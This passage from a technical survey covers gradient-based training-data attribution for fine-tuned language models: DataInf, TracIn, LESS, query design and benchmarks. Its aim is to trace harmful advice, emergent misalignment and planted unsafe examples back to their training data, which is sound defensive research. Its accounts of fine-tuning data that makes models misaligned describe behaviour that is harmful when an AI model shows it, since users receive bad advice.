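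The argument is weaker than it looks, because a simpler limit on the error does not depend on layer size. Neither matrix can stretch a vector by more than $1/\lambda$, and the exact one is never larger than DataInf's, so their difference cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. Kwon and colleagues also say that their own limit may be pessimistic. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DataInf gets worse as adapters grow.

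### The three examples again

At checkpoint 1 of the TracIn calculation, the query's gradient was (1, 1), and the gradients of A, B and C were (0.5, 0.5), (3, 0) and (−1, 0.5). Treat the two parameters as one layer and set the damping to 1. For B, the plain dot product is 3. The terms to subtract from it come from A, B and C in turn:

$$3 - \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1\times 1.5}{1.5} + \frac{3\times 9}{10} + \frac{(-0.5)\times(-3)}{2.25}\right) = 3 - \frac{4.37}{3} \approx 1.54$$

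The table also gives the scores at a damping of 0.18, the value that Kwon and colleagues' rule would produce here.

| Example | Dot product | DataInf, damping 1 | Exact, damping 1 | DataInf, damping 0.18 | Exact, damping 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 3.14 | 1.66 |
| B | 3 | 1.54 | 0.73 | 5.21 | 1.04 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.14 |

B's long gradient makes the first direction sharply curved, so both corrections reduce its lead. At a damping of 1, B's score falls from 3 times A's to 2.1 times with DataInf and 1.3 times with exact inversion. C opposes the query in the first direction and supports it in the second. Exact inversion shrinks the first direction enough to make C a proponent, but DataInf shrinks it slightly too little, so C remains an opponent.

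With less damping, the two methods agree on C's sign but not on the ranking. Exact inversion puts A first and B last, while DataInf still puts B first. Three examples with one extreme gradient are a hard case for DataInf, but they show that changing the damping may flag different training examples, even with exact inversion.

### An advantage for rescaled adapters

Doubling an adapter's matrix $B$ and halving its matrix $A$ leaves the model unchanged but can reverse a ranking by dot product. DataInf avoids this problem if $A$ and $B$ have separate blocks and the damping in each block is proportional to its average squared gradient. Rescaling then multiplies all the gradients in a block by the same number and the damping by the square of that number, so the factors cancel. The cancellation does not extend to more general mixing of an adapter's components.

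The same division by $\lambda_l$ reduces the weight of layers with large gradients. Part of DataInf's advantage over the dot product may come from this reweighting, which a developer could apply without any curvature correction. Kwon and colleagues did not test a reweighted dot product.

### Agreement with exact scores and flipped labels

Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with exact inversion on RoBERTa-large, a text model with 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on four binary classification datasets after flipping 20% of the training labels. The query was the average loss on a validation set. They computed exact scores for adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

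DataInf matched the exact scores better than the other methods at every rank tested. At rank 1 on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, its correlation with the exact scores was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 60% of the variation in the exact scores unexplained, and the agreement generally fell as the rank rose. The comparison stops at rank 4 because exact inversion on MRPC took more than 18 hours at rank 8. Xia and colleagues used rank 128 for LESS, so the experiment gives little evidence of how closely DataInf follows exact scores for adapters of the size developers often use.

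Kwon and colleagues then checked whether the scores could find the flipped labels, assuming that wrong labels raise the validation loss. DataInf had a higher AUC than the dot product and LiSSA on all four datasets. It did about as well as exact inversion overall, and sometimes better, so closeness to the exact score does not fully explain success on this task. They suggest that correct but ambiguous examples can also have large exact scores, or that the damping harms exact inversion.

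DataInf is clearly faster than the alternatives. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs, scoring 4,500 examples took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and 11,279 seconds (more than three hours) with exact inversion.

In a smaller experiment, Kwon and colleagues kept the 70% of examples with the best scores and retrained from scratch. On most of the datasets, the DataInf selection gave higher accuracy than a random 70% or the other methods' selections, and on all but MRPC it also beat the full dataset. But this task was easier than finding the few examples behind one particular behaviour, because a fifth of the labels were wrong and many different sets of deletions would have removed most of the errors.

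Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2024) tested DataInf on larger adapters in *HyperINF*, which introduces a competing method. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at rank 16 on six classification datasets, again with 20% of the labels flipped, and measured how many flipped labels were among the examples each method ranked as most suspect. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

| Share of data inspected | Random | LiSSA | Dot product | DataInf | HyperINF |
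|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36.4% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 46.0% | 57.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |

At 20%, DataInf leads the dot product by 2.1 points. The lead falls to 0.9 points without SST-2, a sentiment dataset on which the dot product's results varied widely between runs.

HyperINF computes a full inverse by Schulz's method, which starts from a rough guess $X$ for the inverse of a matrix $M$ and repeatedly replaces it with $X(2I - MX)$. To make the matrix smaller, HyperINF treats the columns of an adapter's gradient as independent samples from the same distribution. At rank 16, this reduces the memory the matrix needs by a factor of 256. The assumption is idealized, but the results suggest that DataInf misses useful curvature information.

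Zhou and colleagues also tested matrix inversion directly, on matrices built from random vectors. DataInf's error grew with the dimension, while HyperINF's stayed low. This test exaggerates the problem for attribution because it counts errors of scale. When there are many more random vectors than dimensions, the true inverse is close to the identity matrix. With their damping of 0.01, DataInf's formula gives roughly 100 times the identity, so the error is huge but every ranking stays nearly the same.

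Their selection experiment is more relevant because it tests the selected data by training on it. They used rank-64 adapters on Llama-2-7B, scored the training data of four reasoning benchmarks and continued training on the highest-scoring 5% or 20%. At 5%, average accuracy was 45.4 for random data, 44.6 for the dot product, 46.0 for DataInf and 46.2 for HyperINF. At 20%, the figures were 46.1, 46.9, 47.1 and 48.1, in the same order. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, accuracy with DataInf's 5% selection was 37.6, below both random data (38.7) and the dot product (39.3). This fits the view that DataInf works better on smaller layers, although DataInf beat both at 20%.

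### Retrieving examples of the same class

The most striking results in the original paper come from Llama-2-13B-chat, which Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters on three synthetic datasets. Each dataset had ten classes, with 90 training examples and 10 test examples per class. In one dataset, each class was a way of altering a sentence, such as replacing its vowels with asterisks. In the other two, each class was a type of arithmetic problem, with or without written-out reasoning. For each test example, they took the 90 training examples with the highest scores and measured the share from the same class, which they call recall and which would average 10% if the examples were chosen at random.

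On the maths problems, DataInf's recall was 0.999 without reasoning and 0.996 with it, while the dot product's was 0.258 in both cases. Both methods were nearly perfect on the sentence task. The dot product's recall on the maths problems had a standard deviation of 0.388 across test examples, so it must have worked well for some of them and failed for many others. A few classes with large gradient norms could cause this pattern. If so, cosine similarity might have fixed much of the problem, but Kwon and colleagues did not test it as a baseline.

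The classes were also unusually easy to tell apart. Problems in the same class differ only in their numbers, so a keyword search could probably separate the classes too. In the version with reasoning, each class also has its own fixed line of working. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that answer format, rather than task content, governs gradient similarity in language models. Good retrieval on template-built classes may therefore not carry over to data in which related examples have different forms. DataInf's lead was smaller on an image generator trained on three art styles, where its recall was 0.687, compared with 0.533 for the dot product and one third for chance.

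Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, repeated the sentence task and the maths task with reasoning on two smaller models fine-tuned with LoRA. They added a comparison based on hidden states and used Kwon and colleagues' recall measure.

| Task | Model | Dot product | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, original study | Llama-2-13B | 98.5% | 99.7% | not tested |
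| Sentences | Llama-2-7B | 12.6% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Sentences | Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 21.1% | 98.8% |
| Maths, original study | Llama-2-13B | 25.8% | 99.6% | not tested |
| Maths | Llama-2-7B | 85.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Maths | Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 68.0% | 100% |

Both gradient methods did poorly here on the task that had been easy for the dot product in the original study, while the task that had been hard for it was now the easier of the two. DataInf's large lead on the maths problems disappeared. The models differ, and the training settings may too, so the original numbers may still be right, but they are a poor guide to how DataInf will perform on another model. There is little independent evidence for larger models. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, has no DataInf results for eight-billion-parameter models because the method did not scale in its setup.

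Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. On the sentence task and an emotions dataset, selecting by hidden states produced better models than selecting by influence scores. On the maths task, all the selections worked about equally well. In the same study, DataInf was also worse than hidden states at finding harmful examples.

They use a theorem to explain why DataInf and the dot product give similar results. If the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$, so the correction has almost no effect. But this approximation is good only if the curvature is small compared with the damping, and Kwon and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature in $G$. The training gradients also lie entirely within the curved directions of $G$, so the many flat directions have no effect on an exact score.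 A more likely reason for the similarity is the limit on how much DataInf can remove.

Li and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. Equal distances alone do not refute the influence function, because it multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so two movements of the same length can have very different effects on the loss of a harmful answer.

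Retrieving examples of the same class shows that their gradients are related to the query's, but not that they caused the model's answer. In the original study, the fine-tuned model solved only 20% of the maths problems without reasoning, up from 7% before, so for most of these problems training had not led to a correct answer that the retrieved examples could have caused. Sindlinger and colleagues use a stricter design. They split a corpus into sentences with a property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences without it. They train one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property, and check that only the first model has learned it. They then test whether attribution scores find the sentences responsible. In their experiments with GPT-2-type models, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property.

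### More accurate curvature

EK-FAC, an alternative that takes more computation, builds each layer's curvature matrix from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then uses the data to correct the curvature in each resulting direction. EK-FAC requires several eigenvalue decompositions and, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, one more pass over the training data than K-FAC, the uncorrected version.

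In 2023, Kwon and colleagues doubted that EK-FAC could easily handle LoRA, because an adapter's gradients might not have the required form. But each adapter matrix is a linear layer with its own inputs and output gradients. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes earlier work that built K-FAC matrices from these quantities, though to improve training rather than to attribute behaviour.

Other methods return to iteration and try to make it converge. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses the conjugate gradient method on LoRA parameters, computing products with the actual Hessian instead of $G$. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues use EK-FAC to guide a series of corrections much like LiSSA's. They report fewer iterations than the unguided series, higher accuracy than EK-FAC alone and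 significantly better attribution. *Influcoder* instead omits the curvature term from its LoRA scores because estimating it can be unstable.

More accurate curvature may improve attribution on some tests but not others. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) finds that scores computed with more accurate curvature better predict the outputs of retrained models, with EK-FAC consistently ahead of K-FAC, but it does not rank DataInf. Sindlinger and colleagues, who test whether scores retrieve the right examples, found no clear benefit from the same correction and left it out. Yu and colleagues suggest that these results may differ because retrained models vary by chance, so a method that better predicts their outputs will not necessarily be better at retrieving the right examples. Retraining tests on emergent misalignment, which also compare EK-FAC with plain cosine similarity, are more relevant to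 the developer's problem than either kind of benchmark.

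## Turning a selection score into a diagnosis

A developer can reuse a selection method for diagnosis by using the harmful answers as the query and ranking the data the model was trained on. The arithmetic stays the same, but a ranking good enough for choosing data may be useless for finding the cause of a behaviour. A correct ranking can also look wrong when the developer tests it by deleting examples.

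### Enough to produce, enough to prevent

Data selection requires examples that are sufficient to produce an ability. A developer who wants to get rid of a behaviour usually needs to find the examples whose removal prevents it, and the two sets can be very different.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training pairs contain near-identical bad medical advice, and any 30 of them are enough to teach the model the behaviour. Their gradients are almost the same, so a gradient-similarity method gives them almost the same score. Suppose also that the method works perfectly and ranks all 100 at the top.

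| Training data | Bad pairs in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | appears |
| Only the top 30 | 30 | appears |
| Everything except one bad pair | 99 | appears |
| Everything except the top 50 | 50 | appears |
| Everything except the top 70 | 30 | appears |
| Everything except the top 71 | 29 | does not appear |

Retraining without the top 50 examples would show no effect, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the scores are worthless. If a ranking identifies only 70 of the 100 examples, those 70 are more than enough to produce the behaviour, but the 30 that remain after deleting them are still enough to produce it too.

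Leave-one-out retraining does worse here because it scores each bad pair near zero, the same as a harmless pair about gardening. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues consider leave-one-out the worse question to ask when a dataset contains near-copies, and TracIn credits every copy instead.

The developer also wants to know what deletion would do, which TracIn's account of the run doesn't show. The useful version of this question is about groups of examples, but checking every group is impossible, since the number of ways to choose 100 pairs from 10,000 has 242 digits. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that taking the examples with the highest individual scores finds the most influential group only if the effects of its members add up. Here they don't, because each of the 100 leave-one-out effects is zero, while removing the whole group removes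 the behaviour. A practical compromise is to group near-duplicates first, then delete whole groups and retrain, trying several deletion sizes.

Curvature correction also changes the scores of near-duplicates. Suppose all gradients have length 1, the bad pairs' gradients are perpendicular to all the others, and the damping is 0.001. The curvature in the bad pairs' direction is then 100/10,000 = 0.01, so an exact influence function divides each bad pair's dot product by 0.011. It would divide the dot product of a bad pair without copies by 0.0011. Having 99 copies therefore cuts a pair's score to a tenth and moves it towards the leave-one-out result. DataInf would lower the score by only about 1%, and the plain dot product would not change.

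Real fine-tuning data can be just as redundant. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of their bad career advice examples, the misalignment rate barely changed. Training on a random 5% was enough to reproduce it.

Developers can also rewrite the selected examples instead of deleting them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the responses of examples chosen by influence had substantially more effect than deleting those examples or giving them more weight. The target behaviour in that paper was abstaining from unanswerable questions, and some of the chosen examples had responses that failed to abstain when they should have. In the hypothetical case, deleting 50 bad pairs leaves the other 50 with no good answers to counter them, whereas rewriting them adds 50 good answers to prompts nearly identical to those in the remaining pairs. If rewriting removes the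 behaviour, the developer has found an effective place to intervene. This doesn't show that the original 50 responses were necessary for the behaviour, since the good answers may have outweighed the remaining bad ones.

### A few dozen pairs among 100,000

If a third of the examples in the top 5% that LESS selects are useless, the rest can still teach the task. But a diagnosis may depend on only a few dozen examples, so the same error rate could make it wrong.

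Suppose 40 of the developer's 100,000 pairs caused the harmful advice, and all 40 are spread evenly through the top 5% of the ranking, which contains 5,000 pairs. The developer would have to read about 125 pairs to find each responsible one. Published tests are often easier. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones, so 5% of the data was harmful, compared with 0.04% here.

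The developer could delete all 5,000 pairs without reading them. If the only goal is a better model, this may be a good choice, because most fine-tuning runs can lose 5% of their data without much harm. However, the pairs most similar to harmful medical answers may include much of the sound medical advice, which the developer wants to keep. Even if the deletion worked, the developer would not know where the 40 pairs came from, such as a single supplier or a faulty script, so the next dataset could have the same fault.

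A developer could narrow the search by restoring half of the deleted pairs at a time and retraining, but this can also fail when pairs are redundant. If each half contained 50 of the 100 near-identical pairs from the earlier case, the behaviour would return whichever half the developer restored, and the developer still wouldn't know where to look next.

### When only the final model exists

LESS scores estimate how useful an example would be in a future training run, while diagnosis concerns a completed one. TracIn can use checkpoints saved during the completed run, but often only the final model remains.

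In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of access, all of which include the training data. Someone who can rerun the training algorithm can measure how its results depend on each example. Someone with checkpoints can trace the original run. Someone with only the final model, such as an outside auditor who downloads it, can do neither. Wei and colleagues see no way to determine afterwards what an example contributed in this last case, so they propose measuring how sensitive the final model is to each example instead.

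Their standard for this is further training. Starting from the final parameters, they train one copy of the model on the full dataset and another on the full dataset without example $z$. They repeat this with different random orders of the data, $\xi$, and average the difference in the query's loss:

$$a(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(q;\theta_{\xi}^{-z}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\xi}^{\text{all}})\big]$$

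Here $\theta_{\xi}^{-z}$ and $\theta_{\xi}^{\text{all}}$ are the parameters after further training without and with $z$. A positive score means that leaving out $z$ makes the query less likely.

The comparison with the full dataset matters because the final model has usually not converged, so further training changes it even when no example is removed. Suppose the loss on a harmful answer is 1.00 in the final model. Further training on the full dataset lowers it to 0.90, and further training without $z$ lowers it to 0.93. The score of $z$ is 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03, so $z$ is a proponent. Comparing 0.93 with the original 1.00 would give −0.07 and wrongly make $z$ look like an opponent.

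Wei and colleagues show that familiar gradient methods approximate this procedure. Let $R$ be the sum of the training losses, and approximate it near the final parameters by a straight line. To keep the parameters from moving too far, add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ on their movement $\Delta$. The best movements with and without $z$ are then

$$\Delta^{\text{all}} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla R, \qquad \Delta^{-z} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\nabla R - \nabla\ell(z)\big)$$

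They differ by $\nabla\ell(z)/\lambda$. Taking the dot product with the query's gradient gives the difference in the query's loss:

$$a(z) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\langle\nabla\ell(q),\nabla\ell(z)\rangle$$

This is GradDot, apart from a constant. If the approximation of $R$ includes its curvature, the same argument leads to the influence function. This derivation requires enough damping, but it doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum or the model to have reached it. When the model has not converged, the full formula contains an extra term for the movement that further training on all the data would cause. Existing influence methods omit this term.

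Wei and colleagues compared the approximations with actual further training on small networks for tabular data, an image classifier and a BERT sentiment classifier, with mixed results. On the tabular data, GradDot matched well at first, but the match weakened as training continued. DataInf behaved almost exactly like GradDot. Methods with a fuller curvature correction stayed closer over longer training but never matched as closely as GradDot did at its best. On images and text, every method matched much less well. In the sentiment task, leaving out an example almost always had an effect close to zero, and the same two training sentences were the most influential for nearly every test sentence.

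Further training also doesn't reliably show how an example affected the original run. On two of the tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between the gradient scores and the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch. These were small regression networks, and the effect of leaving out a single example is hard to measure, so the result may not carry over to groups of examples in a language model. But it shows that sensitivity and contribution can differ. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once the model has nothing left to learn from an example.

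The procedure takes too much computation for the developer to apply to every pair. For the BERT classifier, leaving out each of 50 examples under 100 random orders took about 1,000 GPU-hours, or 12 minutes per run. Ten or 20 orders gave most of the benefit, but at that rate, even ten orders for each of 100,000 pairs would take 200,000 GPU-hours. The developer could more realistically use the procedure to check a few suspicious pairs or groups, though Wei and colleagues tested it only on single examples.

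A developer who still has the base model and the data could instead run a new warmup on a random 5% sample of the 10,000 pairs. The sample would contain about five of the 100 bad pairs, too few to teach the model the behaviour. The loss on the harmful answers would still be high and their gradients large, so the bad pairs might stand out more than they do at the end of training. However, the scores would come from the new run rather than the original, so the developer would have to confirm them by retraining.

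Full retraining is the better test if the developer can afford it, but it still leaves open whether the question is about one particular model or the range of models that training could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the result of training as a random variable, so removing an example changes the distribution of possible models, including how much they vary. *MAGIC* (2025) instead asks how one particular model would have responded to a change in its data, which is in principle perfectly predictable when the randomness of training is held fixed. Someone investigating an incident may care about the one model that caused it, but a developer planning to train a replacement needs to know what usually happens, so one clean retraining run isn't enough.

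### Cosine scores ignore how far an example moves the model

LESS uses cosine similarity to keep short responses from dominating the selection. For diagnosis, the size of the gradient is part of the evidence.

Among training examples A, B and C from the TracIn calculation, cosine similarity ranks A first at checkpoint 1, but a plain gradient step on B would lower the query's loss three times as much as one on A. B is therefore the better starting point for a developer looking for the cause.

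Wei and colleagues' derivation supports this choice because it produces the dot product and gives no reason to divide by the gradients' lengths. In their experiments, GradDot generally matched further training better than GradCos, although on the image data the overall spread of GradCos scores was closer to the real one.

The drawback is that short responses may then dominate the ranking, and the developer could get a list of one-line answers that have nothing to do with medicine. The preference for short responses is partly a real effect, though, because a short response tends to move the model further than a long one when the training loss averages over the tokens of each response. Xia and colleagues note that the preference is not a failure of the influence formula. Removing this effect helps when choosing a balanced training set, but it can hide what happened in a training run.

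The gradients should use the same weighting as the training run. If the run averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a response of 200 tokens counted ten times as much as one of 20, so the developer should multiply each response's average gradient by its token count. Optimizers such as Adam also change the size of each step, so even a correctly weighted dot product only estimates an example's effect. When dot-product and cosine rankings disagree strongly, retraining without the top group from each in turn would show which ranking is more useful for the behaviour in question.

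### From one bad answer to a behaviour

All of these methods rank training examples by comparing them with a query, so a poor query can ruin the ranking even if the rest of the method is accurate. The developer wants to find what causes harmful advice in general, but has to express that behavior as a single gradient.

Let $u$ be the query vector, so that the score of a training example is $\langle u, \nabla\ell(z)\rangle$, with or without curvature correction. The simplest query is the gradient of one bad answer $y^{\text{bad}}$ to a prompt $x$:

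$$u_{\text{one}} = \nabla\ell(x, y^{\text{bad}})$$

This is the right query to find out why the model became likely to give that particular answer. But the gradient also reflects the answer's topic, language, length and format, and the highest-scoring examples may resemble the answer only in those ways. Kowal and colleagues argue that queries built from a single output favour matches in wording and syntax. A behaviour such as flattering the user can take many forms, so one example is unlikely to represent it well.

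Averaging over $m$ bad answers to different prompts reduces the features that belong to only some of them:

$$u_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla\ell(x_j, y_j^{\text{bad}})$$

If the answers cover medicine, money and car repair, averaging their gradients partly cancels the parts specific to each topic. If those parts are independent, averaging over 100 answers shrinks them to about a tenth of their size. What all the answers share remains, including being in English and giving advice as well as being harmful. Dividing each gradient by its norm before averaging keeps a few short answers from dominating the result.

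### Subtracting a good answer to the same prompt

A good response to the same prompt shares most of the features that the developer wants to ignore. Subtracting its gradient removes them:

$$u_{\text{diff}} = \nabla\ell(x, y^{\text{bad}}) - \nabla\ell(x, y^{\text{good}})$$

A positive score now means that training on the example makes the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) proposed this kind of difference for tracing errors in generated text. The good answer should be as close as possible to the bad one, such as a copy in which a person has corrected only the mistake.

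A simplified model with three parameters illustrates the effect. The first parameter responds to the style of written advice, the second to topic (positive for medicine, negative for finance), and the third to harmfulness. Suppose a harmful medical answer has the gradient (3, 2, 1), a harmful financial answer (3, −2, 1), and a good medical answer (3, 2, −1). The training data contains a good medical example with the gradient (2, 2, −0.5) and a harmful career example with (2, 0, 1).

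| Query | Query vector | Score of sound medical example | Score of harmful career example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad answer (medical) | (3, 2, 1) | 9.5 | 7 |
| Average of two bad answers | (3, 0, 1) | 5.5 | 7 |
| Bad minus good (medical) | (0, 0, 2) | −1 | 2 |

When the query is one bad answer, the sound medical example ranks first because it matches the topic. Averaging corrects the order, but the sound example still looks like a proponent because it shares the style of advice, and only the difference identifies it as an opponent.

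Real gradients don't divide this neatly, and subtraction removes only what the two answers share. If the good answers are all longer than the bad ones, or all tell the user to see a doctor, the query will partly measure length or caution. Developers who write the good answers should therefore match the length and format of the bad ones.

This kind of query received little attention in earlier work on classifiers because it hardly matters with only two labels. Making one label more likely always makes the other less likely, so the two gradients point in opposite directions, and subtracting the second from the first doesn't change the first's direction. But a language model has many possible answers, and training can make a good answer and a bad one more likely at the same time.

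### Using a judge to weight sampled answers

Writing a matching good answer for every bad one is slow, and the written answers may not resemble what the model would produce. Paulo and colleagues instead let the fine-tuned model answer each of 44 prompts ten times. A second model rated each answer from 0 (completely misaligned) to 9 (completely aligned). They subtracted each prompt's average rating from the ratings of its answers and weighted the answers' gradients by the differences.

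They describe this in words and compare it to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates several answers to the same prompt against one another. If $s_{jk}$ is the rating of answer $k$ to prompt $j$, and $\bar s_j$ is the average rating for the prompt, one way to write the query for $J$ prompts and $K$ answers each is

$$u_{\text{judge}} = \frac{1}{JK}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar s_j - s_{jk})\,\nabla\ell(x_j, y_{jk})$$

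A high rating means an aligned answer, so subtracting each rating from the average gives misaligned answers positive weights. For example, four answers rated 1, 2, 8 and 9 have an average of 5 and get weights of 4, 3, −3 and −4. The weights for each prompt add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all its answers share cancels out. Paulo and colleagues' examples of such shared features are writing in English and being able to give advice.

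The method extends bad-minus-good subtraction to many answers of varying quality. Apart from how it weights long and short answers, it estimates how a training step would change the average rating of the model's answers, which is closer to what the developer cares about than the probability of one fixed text. The judge's mistakes still affect the query. If the judge rates long or cautious answers higher, that bias becomes part of the query, because length and caution vary between answers to the same prompt.

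Rare behaviours are another problem. The model in this experiment gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, so the 440 samples contained many misaligned and many aligned answers. If a model gives harmful advice once in 1,000 answers, 440 samples would contain fewer than one harmful answer on average. A prompt adds nothing to the query if its ten answers all get the same rating, so the developer would need many more samples, or prompts that draw out the behaviour more often.

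Because the query is built from the same questions used to measure misalignment, it could fit them too closely. To check this, Paulo and colleagues built the query from half of the questions and evaluated retrained models on all of them. The models showed the same behaviour.

### Using a direction inside the model

Kowal and colleagues use an internal representation of a trait in place of output text. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for an input, and some directions in activation space appear to correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. A developer can find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features.

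Let $v$ be the trait's direction and $a_L(x;\theta)$ the activations at layer $L$ for a test input $x$. The strength of the trait is the dot product $\langle v, a_L(x;\theta)\rangle$, and the query is

$$u_{\text{trait}} = -\nabla_{\theta}\,\langle v, a_L(x;\theta)\rangle$$

The formula needs the minus sign because training moves the parameters against the loss gradient. With it, a positive score means that training on the example strengthens the trait. Kowal and colleagues' published formula omits the sign and multiplies the query by the inverse Hessian.

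With this query, an example doesn't score higher for making a particular sequence of words more likely, which removes the main source of lexical matching. The test input still affects the gradient, because the same parameter change affects different inputs' activations differently. The result also depends on $v$. If the probe was trained mostly on harmful medical advice and harmless advice about other subjects, it may have learned to recognize medicine.

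If the direction was found at layer $L$, the developer has to compute gradients at or below that layer. Activations at layer $L$ do not depend on later layers, so the query's gradient with respect to the later layers' parameters is zero. A method like SimpleLoRIF, which uses only the last four blocks, would give every training example a score of zero for a direction from the middle of the network.

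Kowal and colleagues also derive cheaper scores by simplifying the formula. Leaving out the inverse Hessian and the effect of the parameters on the activations gives $-\langle v, \nabla_{a_L}\ell(z)\rangle$, which measures whether lowering the loss on $z$ would push the activations towards the trait. They relate this to the difference between the activations for the training response $y$ and for the response $y'$ that the model would currently give to the same prompt:

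$$\langle v,\; a_L(x_z, y) - a_L(x_z, y')\rangle$$

The simplest version drops the model's own response and computes only $\langle v, a_L(x_z, y)\rangle$. Scoring 1,000 training examples took 57 seconds with this version, 142 seconds with the difference score and 1,170 seconds with the full gradient method. But the simplest score measures how strongly a training text expresses the trait without accounting for what the model would have written anyway, so an example can score high even if training on it would change the model very little.

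## Tests where the harmful examples are known in advance

Researchers can check a diagnosis by mixing a small labelled set of bad examples into clean data, fine-tuning a model on the mixture and using bad outputs as the query. They then measure how well the attribution scores separate the bad examples from the rest.

Planted examples are usually rare, so most of these studies report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average of the precision at each bad example's rank. Suppose a dataset of 100 examples contains two bad ones, and a method ranks them first and 21st. The precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/21 at rank 21, so the AUPRC is about 0.55, while the AUC is 0.90. A random order gives an AUPRC close to the share of bad examples, here 0.02.

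These tests measure how well a method finds the harmful examples, not whether those examples caused the model's harmful behaviour. In one test from *DATE-LM*, the training data contained 70 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats. With Llama-3.2-1B, even the plain dot product ranked the 70 almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 1.000. But adding them had raised the share of test prompts that got a fully unsafe answer only from 47.3% to 52.7%. Most of the unsafe behaviour was present without them, so finding all 70 would explain little of it.

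### The same methods on selection and detection

*DATE-LM* includes both tasks. For selection, the team chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of three benchmarks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them with a rank-128 adapter. They ran LESS with only one checkpoint to make the comparison with GradCos fair.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
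| BM25 keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| GradCos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Neither gradient method beat the random average on any benchmark. Many of the gaps in the table may be noise, because the random runs differed from one another by up to 1.5 points. RDS+ beat all three random runs on MMLU and BBH, with about half the compute of the gradient methods.

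To test detection, the team planted unsafe examples among 10,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. Each test used one of three sets: 97 examples from ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations between users and chatbots; 66 from XSTest-Response; or 70 from JailbreakBench. Each set made up less than 1% of the data. The query was 10 to 30 held-out examples from the same set as the planted ones. In a harder version, the clean data also contained 66 to 121 refusals, in which the user makes a harmful request and the model gives a safe reply.

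The table gives the average AUPRC over the three sets. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are moderation classifiers that take only the text as input, so their results do not depend on the fine-tuned model. DataInf and EK-FAC needed too much memory and compute for the larger model.

| Detection method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, with refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
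| GradDot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| GradCos | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but they hurt every attribution method and the hidden-state comparison. These methods flagged many refusals as unsafe because the requests and the style look similar. The effect varied by dataset. For the 8B model, LESS fell from 0.767 to 0.114 on JailbreakBench but rose from 0.615 to 0.744 on XSTest-Response.

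Subtracting the gradient of a refusal to the same request from the query gradient should help here, because the harmful request appears in both. None of the attribution methods in the benchmark does this, so the results with refusals may understate how well gradient methods can work with a better query.

Scores also varied widely between the planted sets, which the averages don't show. Without refusals, LESS on Llama-3.2-1B had a perfect score on JailbreakBench but only 0.294 on ToxicChat. JailbreakBench examples are highly structured, while ToxicChat's come from many different users, and a developer's bad data could resemble either.

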